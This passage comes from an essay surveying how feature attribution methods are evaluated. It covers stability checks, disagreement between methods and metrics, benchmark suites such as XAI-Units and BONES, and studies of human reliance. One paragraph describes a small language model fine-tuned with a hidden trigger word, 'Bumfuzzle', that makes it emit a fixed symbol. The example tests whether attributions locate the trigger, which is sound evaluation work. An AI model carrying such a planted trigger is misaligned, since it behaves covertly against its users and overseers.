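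Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez test which features affect the output by varying one at a time and holding the others fixed. They allow the new values to come either from the feature's overall distribution or only from values that fit the other features. With the second option, no feature in the fraud example can vary, because any two of the columns determine the third, so all three would count as unused.

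Deleting the border column because AXE marked it as important would not change the model's decisions. Rawal and colleagues could reply that they want explanations to help people predict what a model will do, and the border column predicts that perfectly. This aim is legitimate, and it resembles the case for conditional Shapley values, which also credit unused features.

### Randomisation and stability checks

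Randomisation checks are useful mainly for catching bad methods. The researcher scrambles the model's weights or retrains the model on random labels, then sees whether the attributions change. Zhou and colleagues trace this check to a 2018 paper by Adebayo and others. If the attributions stay the same, they can't depend on what the model learned. If they change, they depend on the model in some way but may still be wrong. For example, a method that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would pass whenever the correct attributions did.

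Stability checks make small changes to the input instead. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution within a distance r of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|.$$

A constant explanation is perfectly stable, so Yeh and colleagues use this check together with infidelity. They found that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs, within limits, usually improved both scores.

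Large changes in an attribution are also not always a fault. Kiourti and colleagues object that a network may process two images differently even if they look alike to us. When they added slight random noise to an image, the network misclassified about half of the altered copies, and with slightly more noise it misclassified 85 per cent. A faithful attribution should change if the prediction does, so the check may be measuring the network's fragility instead of the attribution method's. They propose comparing only inputs that also give nearly the same network output.

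This removes one cause of unfair penalties, but not all. The flat-topped function described earlier has almost the same output just below and just above x = 1, but its gradient correctly drops from 1 to 0.

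## How far do the scores disagree?

Different attribution methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The scores meant to help choose between these explanations often conflict as well.

### Conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one attribution method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Asked what counted as disagreement, 21 named different top features, 19 named different signs, 18 named a different order among the top features, and 16 named a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. But 24 said the values from different methods can't be compared directly, so they wouldn't have cared much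 about the MAE between a LIME explanation and a SHAP explanation.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement. The last column of the table gives each measure's calculated average for two methods that rank seven features at random, give them random signs, and are compared on their top five.

| Measure | What it records | Average for random explanations |
|---|---|---|
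| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features in common | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and in the same position | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same position and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 |

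Krishna and colleagues used seven features for COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants, and compared the top five. Any two top-five lists from seven features share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. They found slightly higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but random explanations would produce the same pattern.

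Their other datasets were 1,000 German loan applicants, a collection of news sentences, and photographs. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, and boosted trees on the tabular data, and used one neural network each for text and images. (The 2022 abstract gives eight models, but the paper describes these six, and the 2024 version by Krishna and colleagues also gives six.) The attribution methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They ran the sampling-based methods with enough samples that more would hardly have changed the results, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

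On COMPAS, the two slope methods, the gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients also agreed strongly with each other, but neither agreed with either slope method. This fits Koenen and Wright's argument that methods disagree when they measure different quantities. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative in multiple cases.

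Disagreement was worse on text, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpret this as disagreement about more than 90 per cent of the top words, which is too strong because rank agreement counts a word only if both methods put it in the same position. The lists A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A share all five entries but have a rank agreement of 0. The gradient and Gradient×Input shared 61 per cent of their top words.

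For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when scoring single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on the size of the unit scored. It may, but the two pairs also differ in how similar their methods are. LIME and KernelSHAP work in much the same way, whereas Integrated Gradients measures contributions and SmoothGrad measures slopes.

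### How people choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners five pairs of explanations each, all for the COMPAS neural network. In 68 per cent of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Those who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient×Input in 7.0 per cent.

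About a third of the reasons participants gave were about a method's general standing, such as its theory or how recent it was, and 23 per cent were about LIME or SHAP suiting tabular data. Neither kind of reason depends on the explanations shown. Another 32 per cent were about one explanation matching the participant's intuition better, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

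Nineteen participants also answered questions about their own work, and 14 had encountered such disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a metric such as fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86 per cent, for people who use arbitrary heuristics or don't know what to do, is therefore 12 of these 14 people.

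### Conflicting scores for one explanation

Scoring an explanation helps only if the verdict doesn't depend on the choice of metric, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite verdicts. The earlier function outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is on. If both are on and an explanation names only input 1, keeping that input alone leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score. Removing input 1 also leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible score.

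If the model instead required both inputs, the scores would be reversed. Keeping only input 1 would give an output of 0, the worst sufficiency score, and removing it would also give 0, the best comprehensiveness score. An input can be sufficient for the output without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient.

The two scores can also rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to an applicant's risk if the bank's records, a credit bureau's records, or both show a debt, and adds 0.4 for a missed payment. An applicant with all three has a risk of 1.

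| Explanation | Score with this feature alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's record of the debt | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The bank's record scores better on sufficiency and the missed payment scores better on comprehensiveness, even though we know the model completely. Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for these two scores and a version of infidelity. For each pair of scores, they construct two explanations of the same output that the scores rank in opposite orders.

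### Measurements on images

These examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how common they are in practice. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They scored four attribution methods on 10,000 images: the size of the gradient, Gradient×Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces the output back through the network's layers. They also scored an edge detector, which should do poorly because it never uses the network.

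One of Tomsett and colleagues' scores works like deletion and replaces the most relevant pixels first. Another replaces the least relevant pixels first, so a small fall in the output is good. An accurate attribution should do well on both, but the rankings were opposite. With the average colour as the replacement, Gradient×Input was best on the most-relevant-first score and worst on the other. The edge detector was one of the two best when the least relevant pixels were replaced first.

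They give two reasons. First, an edge detector treats large areas of plain colour as irrelevant, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little information. Second, Gradient×Input and SHAP can give negative values, and the least-relevant-first order starts with the most negative pixels. In the attribution, these pixels count against the predicted class, so they aren't irrelevant. Among the 1,600 images on which the network was at most 80 per cent confident, the methods with negative values did better than random on this score.

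Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's α, a statistic from psychological testing:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An α of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and an α of 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. The table covers the four attribution methods and excludes the edge detector. For the first two scores, 100 pixels were replaced.

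| Score | α with average colour | α with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel effects | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, well below 0.65, a common threshold for reliability. But the averages over all 10,000 images were very precise. A developer could therefore reliably find the method with the best average score and still have little idea which method would score best on the next image.

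*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to 14 scores, more than a dozen attribution methods and eight datasets. Most pairs of scores were weakly correlated, and most scores ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image.

The results also depended on the dataset. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, which measures how each neuron's activity differs from its activity on a reference input, with DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT and needs more computation. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, DeepSHAP did better on 60 to 80 per cent of the images by most scores. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. An analyst therefore can't assume that the method that does best on a standard dataset will also do best on their own.

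Two scores can have a low correlation and still rank the same method best, because both papers compute the correlation over images, separately for each attribution method. Suppose method A gets 7, 8 and 9 on three images from one score and 9, 7 and 8 from another, while method B gets 1, 2 and 3 from the first score and 3, 1 and 2 from the other. The rank correlation is −0.5 for each method, yet both scores rank A above B on every image. Low correlations show that the scores vary differently from image to image, but the reversed rankings that Tomsett and colleagues found are stronger evidence that the scores disagree about methods.

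### Measurements on other data and against known answers

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared faithfulness scores for classification on tabular data. They found that the scores disagree and concluded that this leaves users unsure which explanation is most faithful. Chan, Kong and Guanqing, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, also found that such scores rank explanations in conflicting ways.

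Scores can disagree even if one of them is right, so it helps to compare them with a known answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AttributionLab* with a network whose weights they set by hand. The network counts the pixels of several chosen colours and outputs which colour is most common. They therefore knew which pixels matter, and used masks of those pixels as the reference.

They also built a version that imitates how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. If a pixel has a colour outside the designed set, extra channels in the network disturb the counts unpredictably. For both versions, they ranked the attribution methods by how well they matched the masks and by three perturbation metrics: Insertion, Deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed pixels' attributions. The table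 shows the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and the mask ranking.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

For the network that reacts to unfamiliar colours, Integrated Gradients ranked first of eight methods on Insertion and Deletion but seventh against the masks. One misplaced method can greatly change the correlation between such short rankings. If one method moves from first to seventh and the others stay in the same order, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. Deletion's correlation with the mask ranking was 0.47, which implies that it ranked the other seven methods almost as the masks did. Insertion's correlation was 0.02, which means that its ranking differed in many more places.

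With eight methods, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the correlation for Sensitivity-N on the network that ignores unfamiliar colours does. The individual values are therefore weak evidence about how these scores would perform with other methods. The improvement in all three columns is more informative, because the researchers changed only the network's reaction to unfamiliar colours. But they concede that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

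### Measuring the conflict directly

Decker and Tresp (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, analyse the criteria themselves. They propose an index that measures, for each case, how far two criteria systematically conflict. They then use a generalised eigen-analysis, a method from linear algebra, to find where in the attribution the conflict is concentrated.

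Disagreement between scores is easiest to analyse when they share a mathematical form. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) expresses infidelity, a stability score, overlap with a marked region and randomisation checks as squared distances or lengths. With two such scores, an analyst can calculate the best attribution for each and how much each score worsens when its best attribution is replaced by the other's.

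The earlier model x₁ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) illustrates the calculation in a simplified form, though it doesn't reproduce Decker and Tresp's index. For an attribution (a, b), let A be the infidelity when each test removes one feature, and B the infidelity when the test removes both:

$$A=\tfrac12\bigl[(a-3)^2+(b-2)^2\bigr],\qquad B=(a+b-3)^2.$$

A is lowest at (3, 2), while B is lowest wherever a and b add up to 3. The eigen-analysis compares how quickly the two scores get worse in different directions, by solving

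$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}v=\lambda\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}v.$$

The matrix on the left comes from B and the one on the right from A. λ is B's rate of increase divided by A's as the attribution moves away from their best points in direction v. One solution, v = (1, −1) with λ = 0, moves credit from one feature to the other. This leaves B unchanged, so A and B don't conflict about how to divide the credit. The other solution, v = (1, 1) with λ = 4, changes both attributions by the same amount, and B rises four times as fast as A.

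Moving in this direction from (3, 2) to (2, 1) makes A worse and B better, as the earlier infidelity scores showed. The conflict is therefore entirely about whether the attributions should add up to 5 or 3. If the model were linear, a single attribution would be perfect on both scores. A model can be nearly linear around one input and have strong interactions around another, so it makes sense to measure conflict case by case.

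Decker and Tresp report that their analysis of image classifiers provides information that individual scores miss. It can show how much an analyst would give up on one criterion to do better on another, but the analyst still has to decide which matters more.

### Different properties, different settings, or noise

Scores may disagree because they measure different properties, because analysts compute them with different settings, or because of noise. In the either-input model, the two scores clearly measure different properties, since there is no random sampling and both switch inputs off in the same way. The ImageNet results of Gevaert and colleagues also suggest that scores measure different properties. Different scores mostly had low correlations, but versions of the same score that differed only in what replaced the removed pixels (a constant, a blur or random values) had correlations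 of 0.54 to 0.92. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that attribution methods also have different goals and shouldn't always be evaluated together.

A metric's settings can still change which method scores best. Tomsett and colleagues found that Gradient×Input did best on the most-relevant-first score with average-colour replacements, while SHAP did best with random colours. AttributionLab suggests that one reason is the network's reaction to unfamiliar colours, which lowered the match between every perturbation metric and the masks. The Quantus software toolkit's *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* warns that one faithfulness score is likely to be sensitive to the baseline value, the number of features removed at a time and the number of runs.

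In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using inconsistent configurations. They built a platform, Meta-Rank, to assess eight methods on six network designs and four datasets. Consistent settings make results comparable, but the shared settings could still be bad.

The best evidence of noise comes from repeating a measurement. Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images. Each time, they removed random sets of pixels, so the score changed even though the model, the image and the attribution did not. When they removed random sets of image segments instead of pixels, the scores were much more stable on large images.

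The low α values in Tomsett and colleagues' study are weaker evidence of noise, because one method may be better on some images and worse on others. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes training the network differently so that the rankings are more consistent. That might make a benchmark more reliable, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

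### Does averaging help?

Averaging over random sets reduces noise, and if the sets are independent, using four times as many halves the typical sampling error. Averaging over different settings, such as the replacement colour, can also make a result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. But if one setting produces inputs that the model handles erratically, it will distort the average, and it would be better to leave that setting out.

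Averaging scores for different properties doesn't resolve the conflict between them, because the result depends on the weights, and equal weights are also a choice. In the risk example, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 for the bank's record and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the missed payment, so the missed payment scores higher. If sufficiency counts more than twice as much as comprehensiveness, the bank's record scores higher.

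Averaging the scores can also count the same information twice. Gevaert and colleagues found that the most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first versions of a score were largely redundant, and suggested computing only one. Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics so that developers can investigate why the results differ, but an average would hide those differences.

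## Why is there no shared benchmark?

Many researchers propose an explanation method but hardly measure how good its explanations are. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 300 papers that each introduced such a method. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible, and one in five tested the explanations on users. The review also lists twelve properties that an explanation might need, six of which researchers can assess without human participants, according to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues.

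Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Dembinsky and others that counted more than 400 metrics in 41 families. Results are comparable only if researchers apply the same metrics to the same models and data, so several groups have built benchmark suites.

### The main suites

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that names OpenXAI and Quantus among the most popular toolkits. OpenXAI supplies real datasets, models trained on them, and a generator of synthetic data. Quantus supplies more than 30 scores but no data. XAI-Units is a set of small tests, most of which use a neural network with hand-set weights. *BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024) compares software that estimates Shapley values, especially neural networks trained to do so quickly. The table also includes the synthetic framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues and MotionBench-XAI by Papillon and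 colleagues, both mentioned earlier.

| Suite | Data | Reference | Scores | What a top score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI | Real and synthetic tables | For synthetic data, the features that matter in each cluster | PGI, PGU and others | For PGI, noise in the top features changes the output a lot |
| Quantus | The user's own | Depends on the score | More than 30 | Depends on the score |
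| BONES | Tables, images | Shapley values, exact or estimated by regression | Absolute and squared distance, rank correlation, insertion and deletion, run time | For the distances, the estimates are close to those Shapley values |
| XAI-Units | Tables, images, text | Values derived by setting features to a baseline, or a mask of relevant inputs | Squared error, share of attribution inside the mask, infidelity, max-sensitivity | For squared error, the attribution matches the designers' derivation |
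| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | Black-and-white images, time series, tables | Fall in output after one small change or removal | Overlap, divergence, AUC | For overlap, the attribution is proportional to the effects of single changes |
| MotionBench-XAI | Movement, heart signals, sound | Shapley values for synthetic data, none for real data | MAE, correlation, two removal scores | For MAE, the estimates match the Shapley values of one value function |

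Even "exact Shapley values" can mean different things. The marginal and conditional versions described earlier average the model's outputs over possible values of the hidden features. Papillon and colleagues instead set each hidden feature to its average value and run the model once. Suppose the model is x², x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is x = 2, so the output is 4. The model's average output is 1, so x contributes 4 − 1 = 3 under the first approach. Its output at the average input is 0, so x contributes 4 − 0 = 4 under Papillon and colleagues' approach.

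A top score can also depend on which methods took part. BONES converts each method's distance d from the reference into

$$P=1-\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all the methods compared. Methods with distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 get 1, 0.8 and 0. If someone adds a terrible method with a distance of 1.10, the 0.20 method rises from 0 to 0.9 without having changed. The best method always gets 1, however far it is from the reference.

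### One unit test in full

In software engineering, a unit test checks that one small piece of code does what its specification requires. Lee and colleagues apply this idea to attribution methods. One of their tests covers interactions between a continuous feature x and a yes/no feature c, where the output is w₁x if c = 0 and w₂x if c = 1. Their example is a credit score in which the importance of salary depends on whether the client is young or old.

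With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the model is M(x, c) = x + 2xc, which is the function from the first section. The test derives its reference from a baseline of (0, 0) by bringing in c first and x second:

$$\text{credit for }c=M(0,c)-M(0,0),\qquad \text{credit for }x=M(x,c)-M(0,c).$$

At (1, 1), x gets 3 − 0 = 3 and c gets 0 − 0 = 0, so the reference is (3, 0). The Shapley values are (2, 1), because they average over both orders. A program that computes Shapley values correctly will therefore fail this test.

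The table shows the mean squared errors on this test and on another in which c cancels the effect of x. Lee and colleagues ran each test five times, on hand-set networks and on networks trained to do the same task.

| Method | Interaction, hand-set | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-set | Cancellation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
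| Gradient×Input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME, linear fit | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is odd, because on x + 2xc it also gives (2, 1). The hand-set network must differ from that formula when c is between 0 and 1, most likely by switching to the second weight as soon as c rises above 0. No case in the data has a value of c in that range, but Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a path that runs through it, so its score depends on a design choice that doesn't affect any real prediction.

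The winner changes in the cancellation test, where one input cancels another's contribution. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature, which usually lowers a patient's predicted risk but carries little information if the patient has just taken a drug against fever. The reference adds x first and c second, so if x would have contributed 1 and c cancels it, the reference values are (1, −1). The Shapley values are (0.5, −0.5), and the gradient methods give (0, 0) because the hand-set network is flat at that point. Shapley Value Sampling wins because its errors are half as large as those of the gradient methods, even though it doesn't match the reference.

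Both orders are defensible, but they are different targets. In the interaction example, the order from the cancellation test would give (1, 2) instead of (3, 0). On the trained networks, Integrated Gradients and Shapley Value Sampling swap places in both tests, although the gaps between them are smaller than the variation between runs.

The unit tests are more convincing when every reasonable definition gives the same answer. In one test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so these features never affect the prediction and should get an attribution of zero. The DeepLIFT implementation in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and correcting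 it reduced the error to zero.

### Winners that lose elsewhere

No method scores best on all of these suites. Integrated Gradients has no measurable error on XAI-Units' hand-set linear model, but it does much worse on the tabular test of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. They scale the attribution and the reference to each sum to 1, then add up the smaller of the two values for each feature, so a perfect match scores 1. The plain gradient scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

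The reference largely explains this. Each feature can take 101 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and its reference value is how much the output falls when the feature drops by one step. This is almost the same as the slope, so it favors the plain gradient, as using a linear model's weights as the reference did earlier. For a linear model, XAI-Units instead uses each feature's weight times its value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline matches that reference, but the plain gradient doesn't.

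A method can also rank best on one metric and worst on another within the same suite. On the black-and-white bird images, LIME had the worst overlap score of six methods, 0.293, but the best AUC, 0.932, and the best divergence. LIME assigned credit to whole regions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues think this helped it separate the bird from the background, although it failed to show which parts of the bird mattered.

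Papillon and colleagues found a similar conflict with models that predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from recordings of people walking. One version of KernelSHAP replaced hidden time windows with values from other recordings, and another replaced them with averages. For one model, the first version did better on a score that correlates attributions with falls in output (0.96 against 0.83), but the second did better on a score based on removing the top windows in order (0.29 against 0.12). Both scores used each version's own replacement values, so the two versions weren't tested in quite the same way.

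### No agreed target

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set the weights of an image classifier by hand and still had to decide what a correct explanation should mark. They list four candidates:

- the pixels that contribute to the score of the true class;
- the pixels that would contribute to it if they were different;
- the pixels that contribute to the scores of other classes;
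- the pixels that would contribute to those scores if they were different.

They chose the first and acknowledge that some attribution methods are designed to highlight something else.

Two hand-built benchmarks assign different credit to the inputs of even a single logical AND. When both inputs are on, XAI-Units divides the change in output equally, so each input gets half. Brandt and colleagues give each input full credit because the output needs both. For an OR with both inputs on, both benchmarks give each input half. Brandt and colleagues later rescale every explanation so that its largest absolute value is 1, which removes the difference for a lone AND but not for a network that combines ANDs and ORs.

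This problem is less severe in image classification. People can label a photograph "goldfish" before anyone builds a model, and researchers can use the same label to test every model. Some labels are wrong or ambiguous, but people can check them by looking at the photograph. Researchers can therefore keep a hidden test set and score new models on it for years.

Attributions have no such fixed answer, as the earlier example of the animal and the snow showed. Lee and colleagues placed shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution fell inside the shape. DeepLIFT scored 0.944 on a network trained with every combination of shape and background equally common. It scored 0.522 when certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, because the network then learned to use the background. The attribution followed this change in the model, so the score fell, as it should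 for a faithful method.

### Synthetic tasks and settings

Researchers can make up for the missing labels by building the model themselves, but success on such a model may not carry over to ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer with one fixed symbol whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle", so a good attribution should give that word nearly all the credit. They made two versions, and both responded to the word every time. The first still solved 50.8 per cent of a set of maths problems, about the same as the original model. The second, trained more aggressively, solved only 8.0 per cent.

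The simplest method, which removes one piece of text at a time, scored 1.000 on the second version and 0.078 on the first. All five methods ranked in the same order on both, which is some evidence that rankings can carry over. But someone who saw only the perfect score would badly overestimate how clearly the method finds the trigger in a model that still works normally.

The settings used for each method can also decide which one scores better. On the bird images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave LIME 1,500 samples and KernelSHAP 25. Yang and colleagues had found almost no agreement between KernelSHAP runs with 25 samples on restaurant reviews, so LIME's better AUC may partly reflect its larger number of samples. On time series of up to 1,251 steps, KernelSHAP scored only 0.007 on overlap when it treated every time step as a feature. A related method that grouped the steps into windows scored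 0.424, so the low score is more evidence about the effect of grouping than about Shapley values.

### Authors who test their own methods

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, introduces both an attribution method and a benchmark on which it does well. AGOP-IxG starts from the gradient g of the predicted class's score and filters it with a matrix built from the gradients gᵢ of the n training cases:

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i g_i^{\top},\qquad e_j=(x_j-\bar x_j)\,(gM_K)_j.$$

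M_K keeps only the strongest directions in M, and x̄ⱼ is feature j's average over the training data. The method is therefore Gradient×Input with a filter that favours features the model relies on across many cases.

Katakam tested AGOP-IxG on three synthetic tasks with 20 features, only five or six of which determined the outcome. It had the best average rank correlation on all three and gave the least credit to irrelevant features. When features interacted, its rank correlation was 0.534, against 0.466 for SHAP and 0.230 for LIME.

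These results call for caution because the reference is the slope of the rule behind the data times the feature's distance from its average, which is close to what AGOP-IxG computes and not what SHAP computes. This similarity can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's results, because Gradient×Input has the same form and did worse on every task. AGOP-IxG's filter therefore does bring the attributions closer to the rule.

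But the model can differ from the rule, which brings back the blame problem. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks fitted every training label, including the deliberately noisy ones, but got only about 85 per cent of new cases right. Networks that have memorised noise probably use the irrelevant features somewhat. If so, a filter that hides this use improves the score but makes the attribution less faithful. Katakam excludes misclassified cases because the network may have used other features in them, but it may also have used those features in the cases it got right.

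A critic could design a test that the method would fail. Suppose debt has a slope of 1 in every case, while a past bankruptcy has a slope of 1 in one case out of ten and 0 in the rest. In a case where both slopes are 1 and both features are one unit above average, Katakam's form of reference would give the two features equal credit. The filter turns the gradient (1, 1) into (1.1, 0.2), so the bankruptcy gets about 15 per cent of the credit.

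Katakam does report results that don't favour AGOP-IxG. LIME was better at picking the top features on the linear task, 0.915 against 0.895. On two real datasets scored with ROAR, AGOP-IxG came last of five methods on the first and third on the second. LIME came first on the second, although it was the worst method on both nonlinear synthetic tasks. All the ROAR gaps were 0.010 or less, so Katakam concludes that no method dominates, and points out that ROAR tests a ranking averaged over many cases, not individual explanations. AGOP-IxG's speed advantage also doesn't depend on the reference values. SHAP took about 33 seconds per synthetic dataset, and AGOP-IxG took at most 0.1.

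Researchers' own methods don't always score best on the benchmarks they build. Papillon and colleagues developed a new way of filling in hidden features for MotionBench-XAI, but an older one outperformed it on nearly all of their synthetic data.

### One leaderboard or many tests?

One argument for many specialised tests is that a leaderboard would have to average scores for different properties, so its ranking would depend partly on the weights, as noted earlier. Separate results also show where a method fails. For example, the faulty step in Captum would have been much harder to find from an overall rank. Lee and colleagues don't claim to provide a definitive ranking, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues interpret their results as support for a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no attribution method can be best at every task.

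With hundreds of tests available, authors can choose the tests and settings that favour their method. A leaderboard run by someone else would fix the tests and settings in advance and could give every method the same computing budget. Practitioners also need a default method, which a long list of specialised results doesn't give them. These are good arguments for independent testing with fixed rules, but an organiser could enforce the same rules on separate tests without combining the results into one score.

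A benchmark can avoid part of the dispute by asking only for a ranking. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask which earlier step, such as an instruction or a tool's output, led an AI agent to take an action. Their annotations identify one main cause but give it no amount, so they can't be used to compute an error. Instead, they measure how often a method ranks that cause first, and the average of 1 divided by the cause's rank. By such a score, (3, 0) and (2, 1) are equally good answers for the interaction example.

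A conventional leaderboard, such as one ranked by MAE, makes most sense for comparing estimators of one fixed quantity. Even then, small differences between methods may only reflect error in the reference values. For synthetic data with 68 joint-window combinations, Papillon and colleagues had to estimate the reference from a sample of feature subsets. Two references, each computed from 8,192 subsets, differed by about 0.12 on the paper's correlation score, where 0 is perfect agreement. With 32,768 subsets the difference fell to about 0.03, so two methods whose scores are closer than that should count as tied.

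## Do good scores show that an explanation helps people decide?

A radiologist may accept a network's diagnosis more readily after seeing a heat map over the diseased part of a lung. A radiologist who does so trusts, or relies on, the explanation, and the explanation is trustworthy if the radiologist is right to rely on it. An automatic score can't measure trust because it depends only on the model, the data and the attribution, not on the reader. A faithfulness score can be evidence that an attribution is a trustworthy description of the model, at least for the changes the score tests, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is trustworthy. If the network relies on a timestamp, as in the earlier example, a faithful heat map should make the radiologist trust the network's diagnoses less.

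Researchers sometimes present ratings of trust as evidence that an explanation works. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased trust in a model that classifies heartbeats. The paper calls this strong validation of its approach, though it notes that the survey isn't a clinical validation. The ratings don't show whether the reports helped the cardiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that nurses who used SHAP explanations more were more satisfied (correlation of 0.456). But it didn't test whether they read the explanations correctly, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look at them.

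How people act on a prediction is better evidence. They over-rely on a model when they follow its wrong predictions, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance but only 8 that measured under-reliance. Measuring both matters because an explanation that made people ignore the model altogether would eliminate over-reliance.

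### Eight kinds of Shapley value, 3,735 decisions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function affects the people who use the explanations. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ only in what replaces an absent feature. Two use a fixed baseline, one of zeros and the other of averages, and a third draws values uniformly from a fixed range. The marginal and conditional versions work as described earlier. The joint-marginal version draws each absent feature independently of the others. The counterfactual version takes values from an altered case that would get a different decision, and the filtered conditional version takes them from cases whose model output falls in a chosen range.

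The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets covering pregnancies, German loans, incomes, home-equity credit and card payments. For four of the datasets, fewer than 15 per cent of participants said they knew the subject.

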